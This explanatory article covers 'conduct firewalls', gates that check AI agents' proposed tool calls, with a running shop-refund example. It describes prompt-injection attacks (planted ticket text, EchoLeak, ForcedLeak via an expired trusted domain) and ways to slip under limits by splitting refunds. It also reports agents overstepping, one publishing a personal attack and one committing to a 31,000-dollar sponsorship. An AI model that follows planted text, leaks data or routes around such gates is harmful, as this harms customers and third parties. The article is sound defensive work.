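# Conduct firewalls for consequential actions taken by AI agents

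## What a conduct firewall is

A conduct firewall is a check outside an AI model that examines an action an AI agent proposes before another program carries it out. It allows the action, blocks it, changes it, or holds it until a person approves. Developers use these checks for actions that move money, destroy data, disclose private information or make commitments on an organisation's behalf, because an agent with access to a payment system can do real damage with one line of text.

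The phrase "conduct firewall" has no settled definition, and most work on the device uses other names. The closest wording comes from a vendor's white paper, TraceScript's *Agent Action Firewall*. *ElephantBroker* (2026) uses "AI Firewall", *Before the Tool Call* (2026) uses "pre-action authorization", *Sapien* (2026) uses "policy engine", and *Faramesh* (2026) uses "execution control plane". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, uses "action gateways". Other writers prefer "runtime enforcement". "Gate" is a convenient short name for all of these.

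### Agents, tool calls and planted instructions

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are programs it can use to change things outside the conversation. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it a task and a list of tools. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the order number, amount, and destination account for a refund. The harness passes the request to the tool, adds the result to the text the model has read so far, and runs the model again.

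The model never accesses the payment system directly. It writes a request, and a different program acts on it, so a check can run between the request and the action.

Agents need conduct firewalls because of how they choose what to do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that in conventional software, programmers fix the sequence of calls in code and keep it separate from untrusted data. An agent works out its sequence as it goes, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has just read. Anyone who can get text in front of the model can therefore try to steer it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's output, and the model may follow them. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, describe the effect as a drift from the user's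 task to another task found in external data. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions, assumes that planted text can influence which operation the agent requests, the arguments it fills in and the order of its calls.

Suppose a shop's support agent has tools to look up orders, send email and issue refunds. The shop allows refunds of up to $100 to the original payment method without review. A customer's ticket contains a passage meant for the agent, asking for a $900 refund to a new account.

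### One pass through the gate

The agent reads the ticket and looks up the order. If the planted text works, the model writes a tool call to refund 900 dollars to the new account, but at that point none of the shop's money has moved.

The gate receives the call before the refund tool does. *Before the Tool Call* intercepts calls with a blocking hook, so the framework requests a policy decision and waits for it before running the tool. The hook is part of the framework and does not interpret the model's output, so an attacker who has fully persuaded the model has still only made it request a call. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies the same principle to the calls that programs make to the operating system. An operation that its check denies never takes effect, whereas a monitor that reacts to events after they occur cannot prevent the first one.

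Next comes the verdict. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) writes the decision as a function:

$$\pi(I, a, c, x, s) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}, \text{modify}, \text{approve}\} \times \Omega$$

Here *I* is the intent (dealing with a support ticket), *a* is the actor and its authority (the support agent, working for the shop), and *c* is the capability it wants to use (the refund tool). The context *x* would include the order and the original payment method, and the system state *s* might include whether this order has already had a refund. The output is one of four verdicts and a set of obligations Ω, which may be empty or may include, for example, a duty to notify the accounts team. The verdict "approve" means that somebody with more authority must still approve the action before it goes ahead.

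In the shop, the gate allows an 80-dollar refund to the customer's own card. The 900-dollar request breaks the rule on both amount and destination, so the gate holds it for a member of staff, who sees the amount, the unfamiliar account and the ticket, and can reject it. If a shop never pays refunds to new accounts, its gate could deny the request outright. The gate can also modify a call to fix a small mistake. If the agent garbles the card reference on an 80-dollar refund, the gate can substitute the payment method on file.

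Designs differ in how many verdicts they use. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026), a gate for agents that run on a developer's own machine, can allow, deny or ask. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) runs each call through a series of layers that can only pass or deny it, and a single denial is final. Designs also differ in what happens after a denial. *Sapien* returns the denial to the agent so that it can correct itself, on the reasoning that sending every blocked call to the user makes the user do the enforcing. When *Kairos* (2026) holds an effect, the agent keeps working against a provisional state, and the monitor decides whether to allow the effect just before it becomes real. This cannot work when the agent needs the actual result to continue, as when it fetches a web page, so in those cases *Kairos* decides before the request goes out.

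If the verdict is favourable, a separate component executes the action using credentials that it holds, such as the keys or passwords for the payment service. If the payment key were in the agent's context window (the text the model can see), the agent could use it directly, or planted text could lead the agent to disclose it. Either would allow payments to bypass the gate. OpenAI therefore advises companies to keep the use of credentials outside the context window. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user's approval is valid, and executes only the operation that matches it.

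Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, go further and separate the verdict from the power to act on it, because a verdict can go stale if evidence expires, the policy changes, or something alters the action after the check. An "allow" can support a separate grant, which covers one exact action and works once. They ran 100 trials in which 32 simultaneous attempts competed to use the same grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial. The test used a minimal implementation with its records in memory, so it shows that the logic runs but little about how a live payment system would behave. Still, the shop would clearly want these limits, so that an approved 80-dollar refund is not sent twice or changed to 900 dollars.

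After execution the result returns to the model, a log records what happened, and the loop starts again.

### Filters on text and gates on actions

Much of what vendors and researchers call a guardrail is a text filter, which checks the prompt going into the model or the answer coming out. Aravind puts two well-known toolkits, LlamaFirewall and NeMo Guardrails, mainly in this group and treats *AgentWall* as a complement to them because it intercepts commands, file operations and tool calls before they reach the machine.

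A text filter on the shop's tickets would have to tell a planted instruction from an angry customer's demand for money, even though the attacker chooses the wording. The gate can stop the 900-dollar refund without detecting an attack, because the request breaks the rule whether the model followed planted text, misread the order or miscalculated the amount.

On the other hand, a gate on tool calls doesn't help when the agent insults a customer or invents a returns policy in a chat reply, because no tool call is involved. Email falls in between, because a gate can easily check the recipient but has to read the free-text body much as a text filter would. In *ElephantBroker*, one layer intercepts tool calls and another scans the model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch tool requests that the first would miss.

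In this literature, "firewall" can refer to controls on messages, data or actions. Abdelnabi and colleagues use it for all three. Their input firewall converts messages from outsiders into a fixed format for the task, their data firewall strips the user's information down to what the task needs, and their trajectory firewall has the agent correct its own poor choices. In the designers' own simulated travel-booking testbed, the three together cut leaks of private data from 70% to under 2%, and reduced an attack that deleted calendar entries from 45% to zero. Only the trajectory firewall concerns actions, and it relies on the agent to correct itself rather than on an outside component that refuses to execute a call.

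### How far the network comparison goes

Abdelnabi and colleagues borrowed the term from network security, where a firewall monitors traffic, applies a defined policy to it and forms a barrier between trusted and untrusted components. A gate similarly sits in the path of requests and applies rules that people can write down and inspect, without needing to know why a request arrived.

A network packet has fixed fields that rules can check, such as the source and destination addresses, the port and the protocol, and each field means the same in every packet. The shop's refund call is almost as structured. A shell command, a line of text that tells an operating system what to do, is harder for rules to check. *Tether* (2026) notes that earlier monitors for agents assumed structured calls with their targets explicit in the arguments, and a shell command need not show its targets that way. Running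 the command to find its targets is unsafe because it may change the machine or send data over the network.

In Aravind's own trial, *AgentWall* gave the expected verdict on 13 of 14 test calls. The exception was a command to delete a test folder under "/tmp", which the gate denied when it should have asked the user. The policy had a rule against deleting the root directory, "/", but the rule matched on the start of the path, and every full path on such a machine starts with "/". The error was on the safe side, and 14 calls are too few to measure accuracy well, but it shows how easily a rule that matches characters can fail to match what its author intended.

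Even when a gate has clear fields to check, it can approve an action the agent was not authorized to take. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the vendor is on the permitted list and the amount is within the limit, a gate that checks only those two fields would approve the payment, even though renewal is a new contract and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts.

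*Kairos* explains the general difficulty in terms of provenance and intent. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where information came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user wanted, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that can only allow or block an action must therefore err towards refusing legitimate work or towards releasing attacks. The shop's rule makes some errors of both kinds. The gate allows an 80-dollar refund to the original card whether the parcel went missing, the customer is lying or planted text asked for it, because all three requests look the same. An honest claim for 150 dollars has to wait for a person. This seems a reasonable compromise for refunds, because the rule caps the size of each mistake and sends the money somewhere the shop already knows. An equivalent rule is less obvious for an email or a deleted file,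 where there is no amount to cap, and this affects the choice of which actions to gate.

### The reference monitor

An idea closely related to the conduct firewall appeared in computer security in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and some of those people would be writing programs on them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes what a panel considered the main unsolved threat, a "malicious user" who has legitimate access and tries to subvert the controls through programming. Barriers around the system can't stop someone already inside it, so the panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do.

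A gate does the same for tool calls. The parallel with the malicious user is also fairly close, because planted text that succeeds works like a program that an outsider runs with the agent's permissions.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof. The system must always invoke it, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, so that people can know it works in every case.

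The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was not always in force, because most of the operating system ran with it suspended, even while doing work on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could verify.

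Security engineers now call the second requirement complete mediation. For an agent, it means that no consequential action can execute without passing the gate. *Causality Laundering* claims all three properties for its monitor, which is the only proxy between the model's client and the tool server, runs in a separate process from the model, and decides through four deterministic layers that engineers can test one at a time. The claim to complete mediation holds for the deployment the paper describes. Wu and colleagues make the general point that complete mediation depends on how a particular system is wired, and that a correct decision procedure does not establish it. Gates that consult a second language model, as *AgentBouncer* does for requests outside its preset profile, also have difficulty meeting the smallness requirement, because nobody can currently analyse a large language model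 completely.

Agents also make complete mediation harder. Zhou and Zhang observe that one agent action may set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside services, so a check on the first call may miss the later ones. Ordinary setups can have this problem too. Suppose the shop's developers give the support agent a shell so that it can read server logs, and the payment key sits in a file on that server. The agent can now call the payment service directly, bypassing the gate in front of the refund tool. OpenAI warns about combining a shell with unrestricted network access.

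Even with every path closed, the gate depends on what other people supply. *Agenra* lists these dependencies, including tool descriptions, the classification of sources and the rules for trusted lookups. A compromised directory can return the wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly, and no monitor can enforce a requirement missing from its policy. If an attacker first changes the "original payment method" in the shop's order records, a 100-dollar refund to the attacker's account satisfies the rule, and the gate allows it.

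## Which actions should pass through the gate

The shop has a rule for refunds, but its support agent also looks up orders, reads tickets and sends email. The shop has to decide whether those calls need rules too, and which calls should wait for a member of staff. A rule takes a fraction of a second and can be applied to every call, while a person can review only a few calls properly. The shop can therefore apply a rule to an action without also having a person review it.

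### Criteria from tort law and insurance

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", a standard of care for companies that build agents. It draws on American tort law, which decides who pays when one person's conduct harms another. Before any high-risk action, the agent would have to describe what it plans to do and get the user's confirmation. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, is financially material or has legal consequences.

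Yao compares an agent that chooses its own means to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the methods the contractor picks. By analogy, if an agent picks a harmful method, liability could fall on the company that let it act without spending caps or confirmations. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to sign contracts might share that liability.

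Two incidents from early 2026 test the criteria. In the first, according to a press report that Yao cites, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was financially material and looked like a contract, so under Yao's standard the agent should have stopped to ask. However, the agent made the commitment in a negotiation, before any money moved, so a gate on the payment tool alone would have triggered too late to prevent it.

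In the other case, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had allowed it to blog and did not review the post. The agent could have deleted the post at once, but anyone who had already read it would still remember it. A spending limit would miss this action because no money was involved, but the criterion of harm to third parties covers it.

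Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before some commands and network requests. Yao worries that these gates are based on technical risk, and publishing a blog post carries almost none. Yao's criteria are still loose. Yao gives no figure for "financially material", and the paper's separate rule for classifying court cases replaces that criterion with whether an action falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

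*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives a more exact definition. Chen wants to insure agents one action at a time, charging for the risk of each action before it happens, and so has to define which actions count. The definition divides the state of the agent's environment into internal and external parts. A contract lists what belongs to the external part, such as financial ledgers, persistent databases, communications with third parties, legal commitments, security permissions and production systems (the live systems that customers or staff rely on).

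An action *a* is "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions. It must change the probabilities for at least one external component, compared with doing nothing:

$$P(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid do(a)) \neq P(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid do(\text{nothing}))$$

Here *s*<sup>ext</sup> is the external state one step later, and *do(a)* means that the agent carries out the action. The agent must also be unable to reverse the change by itself, freely and at once, within the contract's time and cost limits.

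If the shop refunds 80 dollars by mistake, it can ask the customer to return the money, but the agent can't simply take it back. The refund therefore has a side effect in Chen's sense, and so does a refund of five dollars. The definition has no minimum size because the charge accounts for size. Chen bases the charge on the difference in risk between the action and a "safe default", a milder action with the same purpose. Saving a draft is the safe default for sending an email, and logging a proposed deletion is the safe default for deleting a database table. The contract fixes these defaults in advance so that an operator can't choose one afterwards to make the charge look small. The agent starts with a budget. If the budget doesn't cover a cautious estimate of the next charge, the gate blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or refers the decision to a person.

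Chen's definition is a good starting point for deciding which actions a rule should examine. But it includes every email, so it is too broad for deciding which actions a person should review. Yao's narrower criteria are better for that.

### Seven common actions

The table applies both sets of criteria to typical cases. A particular system could differ, especially in what it can undo.

| Action | External state changed (Chen) | Can the agent undo it alone? | Criteria it may meet (Yao) | Reasonable treatment |
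|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Financial ledger | No, once someone else has the money | Irreversible, financially material | Rule on every payment; a person above a limit or for a new payee |
| Deletion | Database | Only with a backup it can restore | Irreversible | Rule on every deletion; a person if there is no backup |
| Outgoing message | Third-party communications | No | Affects third parties, legal consequences | Rule on recipients; a person for commitments and publication |
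| Permission change | Security permissions | Often | Depends on what follows | A person |
| Code deployment | Production system | Sometimes, by restoring the old version | Affects third parties | Automatic tests, then a person |
| Disclosure of private data | Third-party communications | No | Irreversible, affects third parties, legal consequences | Block unless the recipient is entitled to the data |
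| Read of private data | None | Nothing to undo | Usually none | Limit to the task and record for later checks |

Payments and disclosures should clearly pass through the gate. Code deployment is a harder case because a shop can restore the old version of its website but can't recover orders that the faulty version lost. In OpenAI's guide, a coding agent may propose a fix and open a draft for review, but may not merge the change or put it into production.

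A reversible action still needs a gate if it makes irreversible ones possible. Chen's definition, read literally, misses this case. Suppose the support agent gives itself an administrator's rights. It can easily remove them in the next call, so under the definition the change has no side effect, even though security permissions are on the list. But until the agent removes those rights, it can do anything an administrator can, including things that can't be undone.

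Messages are difficult because a commitment can appear anywhere in free text. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. A company can therefore owe money even if its software never calls a payment tool. An undated opinion article from the technology publisher O'Reilly proposes that every consequential action reach the gate as a structured call, never as prose. The shop could give its agent an "offer refund" tool with a field for the amount, and forbid it to offer refunds any other way. This would help with ordinary mistakes, but a manipulated agent could still promise a refund in an email.

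### Why a harmless-looking read can matter

Looking up an order changes nothing in the shop's records, but a later step can send out what the agent has read. For example, a ticket might contain planted instructions to look up the last 20 orders and include the customers' names and addresses in the reply. The lookup and the reply are both routine calls, so a gate that checks each call separately could allow both, and the agent would send those customers' details to the stranger who wrote the ticket.

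OpenAI calls sensitive data combined with an external send a "disclosure path", and advises companies to test tools together as well as individually. A person who approves or rejects an email controls only that email. The agent has already read the data, which may still leave by another permitted route. For example, when the agent fetches a web page, it chooses the address and can write data into it.

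Deployed products have had this weakness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker expose sensitive data by sending a specially written email, without the user doing anything. In ForcedLeak, which O'Reilly describes, researchers at the security company Noma planted instructions in a web form that fed Salesforce's customer database. When an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, the agent also sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

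In ForcedLeak, the destination passed a check, which is a reason to limit both what an agent can read and what it can send. The shop could restrict lookups to the order the ticket concerns, so there is little to leak. It could also apply a stricter rule to messages once the agent has read private data, but the gate would then need to track earlier calls. Asking a person to approve every read would be impractical because agents read constantly.

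### Guidance from OpenAI and public bodies

OpenAI generally advises applying stronger controls as the potential impact of an action rises. It says companies should explicitly define boundaries for production changes, movements of sensitive data, and material external or financial actions. Each boundary needs an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path. OpenAI suggests ranking deployments by their "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing the agent can finish before somebody or something else makes an independent decision. For the shop's agent, this would be an 80- or 100-dollar refund if the gate works, and the whole balance of the payment account if the agent can get round it.

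*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more specific about human approval. The agencies want a person to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and deletion of critical records. They advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that requests to delete logs should wait for a person's approval and that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, which closes the gap in Chen's definition.

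The agencies also insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. This is sensible, because if planted text can persuade an agent to request a 900-dollar refund, it can probably persuade the agent that the refund is routine. Yao's standard has the same weakness, because the agent describes the action that the user confirms. OpenAI's advice to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination would help if the gate takes these details from the call itself.

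In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments in January. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting to agents. The most repeated requests in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) include a deterministic policy layer and human oversight that varies with risk. NIST's summary does not adopt the commenters' requests as requirements. NIST also plans a series of "control overlays", which will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents.

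Many of the filings also cited lists of leading risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. O'Reilly notes that OWASP's list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. A developer can learn from that ranking how an attack is likely to arrive, but still has to work out which of the agent's actions would do harm if the attack succeeded.

### A cost rule for individual checks

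Words such as "material" and "high impact" leave open how large a refund must be before a check is worth its cost. A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, is to gate an action when

$$p \times d \times L \times (1 - r) > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches a wrong action, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *r* is the share of the loss that the shop could recover, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average.

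Suppose that 1% of refund requests are wrong, staff catch 80% of the wrong ones, the shop recovers none of the money it wrongly refunds, and each review costs 3 dollars of staff time. Reviewing a 900-dollar refund prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × 900 = 7.20 dollars, which is more than the review costs, but reviewing a 40-dollar refund prevents an average loss of only 0.32 dollars. The break-even point is 375 dollars. The shop's actual limit of 100 dollars would make sense if nearly 4% of requests were wrong.

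The other terms matter as much as the amount. If the shop could recover two-thirds of the money, reviewing the 900-dollar refund would prevent an expected loss of only 2.40 dollars, which is less than the review costs. If the money is going to an unfamiliar account and the chance of error is 20%, reviewing even a 40-dollar refund is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of 6.40 dollars, so the shop's rule includes the destination as well as the amount. If the check is a line of code costing a tiny fraction of a cent, almost every refund is worth checking. This supports running automated rules on everything and reserving human review for a few cases.

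The rule is easy to misuse. The shop will know *L* for a refund but can only guess at it for a leaked address or a defamatory post. It may also count only its own losses, and then it will check too little whenever customers or strangers bear the harm. Yao's third-party criterion helps correct this because it doesn't depend on the shop's losses.

### Refunds that stay under the limit

The calculation also treats each refund as a separate event with an average chance of being wrong, which an attacker can exploit. An attacker could buy 3,600 dollars' worth of goods, keep them, and use planted text to make the agent refund the money to the original card in 40 payments of 90 dollars. Each payment is below the shop's 100-dollar limit. The cost rule doesn't require a review either, since reviewing each payment would prevent an average loss of only 0.72 dollars. The gate allows all 40, and the shop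 loses 3,600 dollars without any staff seeing the refunds.

The 1% figure is wrong for these refunds, because every one is fraudulent. With *p* = 1, reviewing one 90-dollar refund would prevent an average loss of 72 dollars. The shop can't tell from one call that the refunds are fraudulent, but it can notice their total.

O'Reilly's sample policy for a procurement agent has the same weakness. It sends invoices above 10,000 dollars to a person and rejects those above 50,000 dollars. Six invoices of 9,000 dollars each would total 54,000 dollars and get no human review. The article mentions that a gate should enforce rate limits, but the sample contains none.

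Chen's remedy is to charge for accumulated exposure. Let *E* be the total refunded so far and let Φ(*E*) be the total charge for that exposure. A new refund of size Δ*E* then costs

$$\Phi(E + \Delta E) - \Phi(E)$$

In the sum of these charges, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the charge at the final total minus the charge at the start. Splitting a 3,600-dollar refund into forty refunds of 90 dollars therefore doesn't change the total charge.

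A shop can get much of the benefit from a simple cumulative limit. If it allows 500 dollars of refunds a day to one card without review, five of the 90-dollar refunds go through, for a total of 450 dollars, and the gate holds the sixth because it would exceed the limit. An attacker who waits can still collect the full 3,600 dollars in eight days, so the shop also needs a limit over a longer period.

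Chen's result holds only within a fixed boundary, such as one company, one period and one type of action. An attacker can try to get around it by starting new sessions, using related accounts or giving the same action another name. In the shop, this might mean using several cards or asking for store credit. Chen suggests rolling time windows, combining accounts under common control, and linking equivalent types of action. But if one daily limit covers the whole shop, honest refunds may use it up on a busy day, or an attacker may use it up on purpose to delay everyone else's. A tight limit per customer with a looser one for the whole shop seems a better compromise.

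### Gating little and denying by default

There is a good case for holding back few actions, because each false block delays or refuses legitimate work. The cost of checking should include that loss. If the shop's reviewers also turn away 2% of honest claims, and each refusal loses 100 dollars in business, the cost of a review rises from 3 dollars to about 5 dollars and the break-even refund rises to about 625 dollars. False blocks may also fall unevenly. Aldridge and Krawciw warn that a model tuned to catch fraud, without a reviewed limit on false alarms, can decline some groups of customers disproportionately.

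Too many approval requests also make each review less useful. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation requests, and that nobody has yet tested the proposed standard on real users. In the cost rule, tiredness lowers *d*. If reviewers who once caught 80% of wrong refunds now catch 30%, reviewing a 900-dollar refund saves an average of 2.70 dollars, less than the review costs. Sending reviewers the small refunds can therefore make reviewing the large ones cost more than it saves. OpenAI adds that controls which obstruct legitimate work may push users towards tools with weaker oversight.

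Denying by default means that the gate refuses any action a rule doesn't expressly permit. The argument for it is that designers can't foresee every dangerous action. If a developer instead lists the dangerous actions and allows the rest, the gate will let through any that the list omits. OpenAI gives the example of a connector (a link between an agent and an outside service) that can only read until an update lets it write as well. A list of dangerous actions written before the update would miss the new one, while a list of permitted actions would exclude it until somebody reviewed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend lists of approved tools, and defaults that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. For now, they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would keep many consequential actions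 from ever reaching a gate.

The gate can block unlisted actions automatically, so denying by default need not exhaust reviewers. The shop could permit order lookups for the current ticket, replies to the customer and small refunds to the original card, send larger refunds to staff, and block everything else. This works because a support agent has a narrow job. A general coding agent may summarise a file, write a program, run it and query company data in one session, as O'Reilly points out, and nobody can list all of its legitimate actions beforehand. O'Reilly proposes granting permission for each action as it arises, with automatic approval for reading a document and a stricter check for querying the company's data. Even then, permission to run a program doesn't limit what the program does, so the developer also has to confine it to an environment where it can do little damage.

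## How a gate reaches its decision

A gate could reject the 900-dollar refund because the amount is over the limit, the order has already had a refund, the account number came from the ticket, the payment doesn't serve the agent's task, or a staff member says no. Each reason requires a different gate design. Each design needs different information and fails when that information is wrong.

### Rules over the tool and its arguments

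The simplest gate compares each tool call with a list of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, build each rule from an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. A policy for one of the shop's tickets might look like this in pseudocode:

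```
forbid refund        when amount > 100              else ask staff
forbid refund        when account != "card-4417"    else ask staff
allow  refund        when amount <= 100 and account == "card-4417"
allow  lookup_order  when order_id == 5521
allow  send_email    when to == "customer@example.com"
block everything else
```

When the agent requests a 900-dollar refund to a new account, the gate picks out the rules about refunds and tries the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rule. The amount is over 100 dollars, so the gate refers the call to staff. An 80-dollar refund to card-4417 breaks neither "forbid" rule and fits the "allow" rule, so the gate allows it. A call to delete the customer's account fits no rule, so the gate blocks it by default. The gate uses no language model to make these decisions, and the same call under the same policy always gets the same verdict.

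The policy names a particular card because Progent's conditions compare arguments with fixed values. A rule written last month can't refer to "the card that paid for this order", so something has to fill in the card number for each ticket. Shi and colleagues use a language model for this, which writes a first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes sending a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes to permit Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the permission to that name.

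The model that proposes changes reads tool results, so planted text can influence it. Shi and colleagues therefore check each proposal with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver checks whether the new policy *P′* satisfies

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

When Progent updates a policy, a solver checks whether the new policy allows anything the old one blocked. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its constraints. The solver detects such a relaxation, but whoever approves changes still has to refuse it.

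Automatic narrowing can do harm too. Suppose the policy allows refunds of up to 100 dollars to any account until the order lookup supplies the card number. If text in the ticket causes the model to fill in the attacker's account instead, the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so it takes effect without approval. The gate then allows a 90-dollar refund to the attacker and blocks refunds to the real customer. The shop would do better to have ordinary software copy the card number from the order record.

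*Before the Tool Call* uses rules that no model writes or changes while the agent runs. Each agent has a "passport", a signed file that lists its capabilities and limits. For every call, the gate checks that the passport is active and covers the requested capability, that a set of rules for that capability exists, and that the agent meets the required level of identity verification. It then denies the call if any rule is broken. If the authorization service is down, the gate denies the call unless the operator has chosen otherwise. The author, whose company develops the system, reports a median decision time of 53 milliseconds.

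The paper's sample refund rules require an amount, a currency and a reason code, and they deny the refund if the amount is over the limit or the currency or reason is not on the approved list. With a limit of 100 dollars, these rules stop the 900-dollar refund. They would allow a 90-dollar refund to a new account, because none of them checks the destination. The reason code adds little protection, since the agent fills it in and can take the code from planted text. The printed algorithm also can't hold the 900-dollar refund for staff approval, because its approval step comes after the rule check, which denies any call that breaks a rule. The reference implementation doesn't include the approval step yet.

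Gates of this kind rely on the agent framework sending them every call and on someone having written the right rules. *Before the Tool Call* also assumes that attackers don't have the keys used to sign passports. Even if these conditions hold, an attack can stay within the rules. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into favouring one product among several valid options.

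### Rules over what has already happened

To stop a run of 40 refunds of $90 each, the gate has to keep track of earlier calls. In *Sapien*, a policy is a pattern for a whole sequence of calls. The pattern can store the result of one call under a name, and conditions on later calls can refer to that result.

For instance, a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". When the agent starts, nobody has told it who that person is. The policy requires the agent to list the user's transactions first, and then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount in last week's list. The shop could use the same approach for its refunds. This pseudocode is an illustration and simplifies *Sapien*'s notation:

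```
lookup_order(5521), store the result as "order"
then, any number of times:
    refund(account, amount)
        when account == order.payment_card
        and  amount + refunds already made <= 100
```

The 900-dollar refund fails on both conditions. A refund of any size fails if the agent has not yet looked up the order. After an 80-dollar refund, a further 30 dollars would fail because the total would be 110 dollars.

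A pattern can also stop the agent from sending private data it has read. If the policy permits any number of emails followed by any number of customer lookups, the agent can't send an email after its first lookup. That would be too strict for a support agent, which has to look up the order before replying. The shop could instead require that, after the lookup, the agent email only the address on that order.

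Each *Sapien* policy covers a single task, however, so the total resets with each ticket. An attacker who sends 40 tickets can still collect $3,600. A daily limit needs a record that outlasts the task, such as the shop's payment ledger. The policy could require the agent to look up the card's recent refunds in the ledger and add them to the total.

In *Sapien*, a model writes the policies before the agent reads any outside content. The model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so outside content can't change the policies. The design assumes that the request really comes from the user, that the tools behave as documented, and that the model turns the request into a suitable policy.

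The last assumption is difficult for the shop, because "deal with this ticket" gives the model very little information. When a user delegates instructions to another source, *Sapien* can leave a hole in the policy and fill it in once the agent has fetched that source. This is reasonable for the user's own to-do list, but if the source is a customer's ticket, an attacker who writes the ticket also helps write the policy. *Sapien*'s security analysis assumes that a hole filled from attacker-controlled text permits every call. The shop should therefore state its refund limits in the request and treat the ticket only as data.

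### Labels on where data came from

The rules so far look at the value of an account number. Information-flow control looks at its origin. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach labels to all the data an agent handles, in a system they call FIDES. One label marks data as trusted (**T**) or untrusted (**U**), and anything that combines the two is untrusted:

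$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

In its basic form, the gate permits a consequential action only if the tool call and all its arguments are trusted.

Suppose the shop's ticket system returns an order number and a message. The order number comes from the customer's login, so the shop labels it trusted. The message contains whatever the sender typed, so the shop labels it untrusted. When the agent reads the message, its whole context becomes untrusted, because nobody can trace precisely which words influenced a model's output. The model then writes a call to refund 900 dollars to the attacker's account. The amount and the account both inherit the untrusted label, so the gate blocks the call without needing to detect the planted instruction or that the account is new.

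The same gate also blocks the legitimate 80-dollar refund, because the agent read a ticket before requesting it. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. It stores the ticket's text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers a restricted question, such as whether the customer reports a missing parcel. The answer is still untrusted, and planted text can change it from "no" to "yes". But the shop's policy can accept it because a yes or no carries only one bit of information, which is too little to include an account number. The planning model then requests a refund using the price and card number in the order record.

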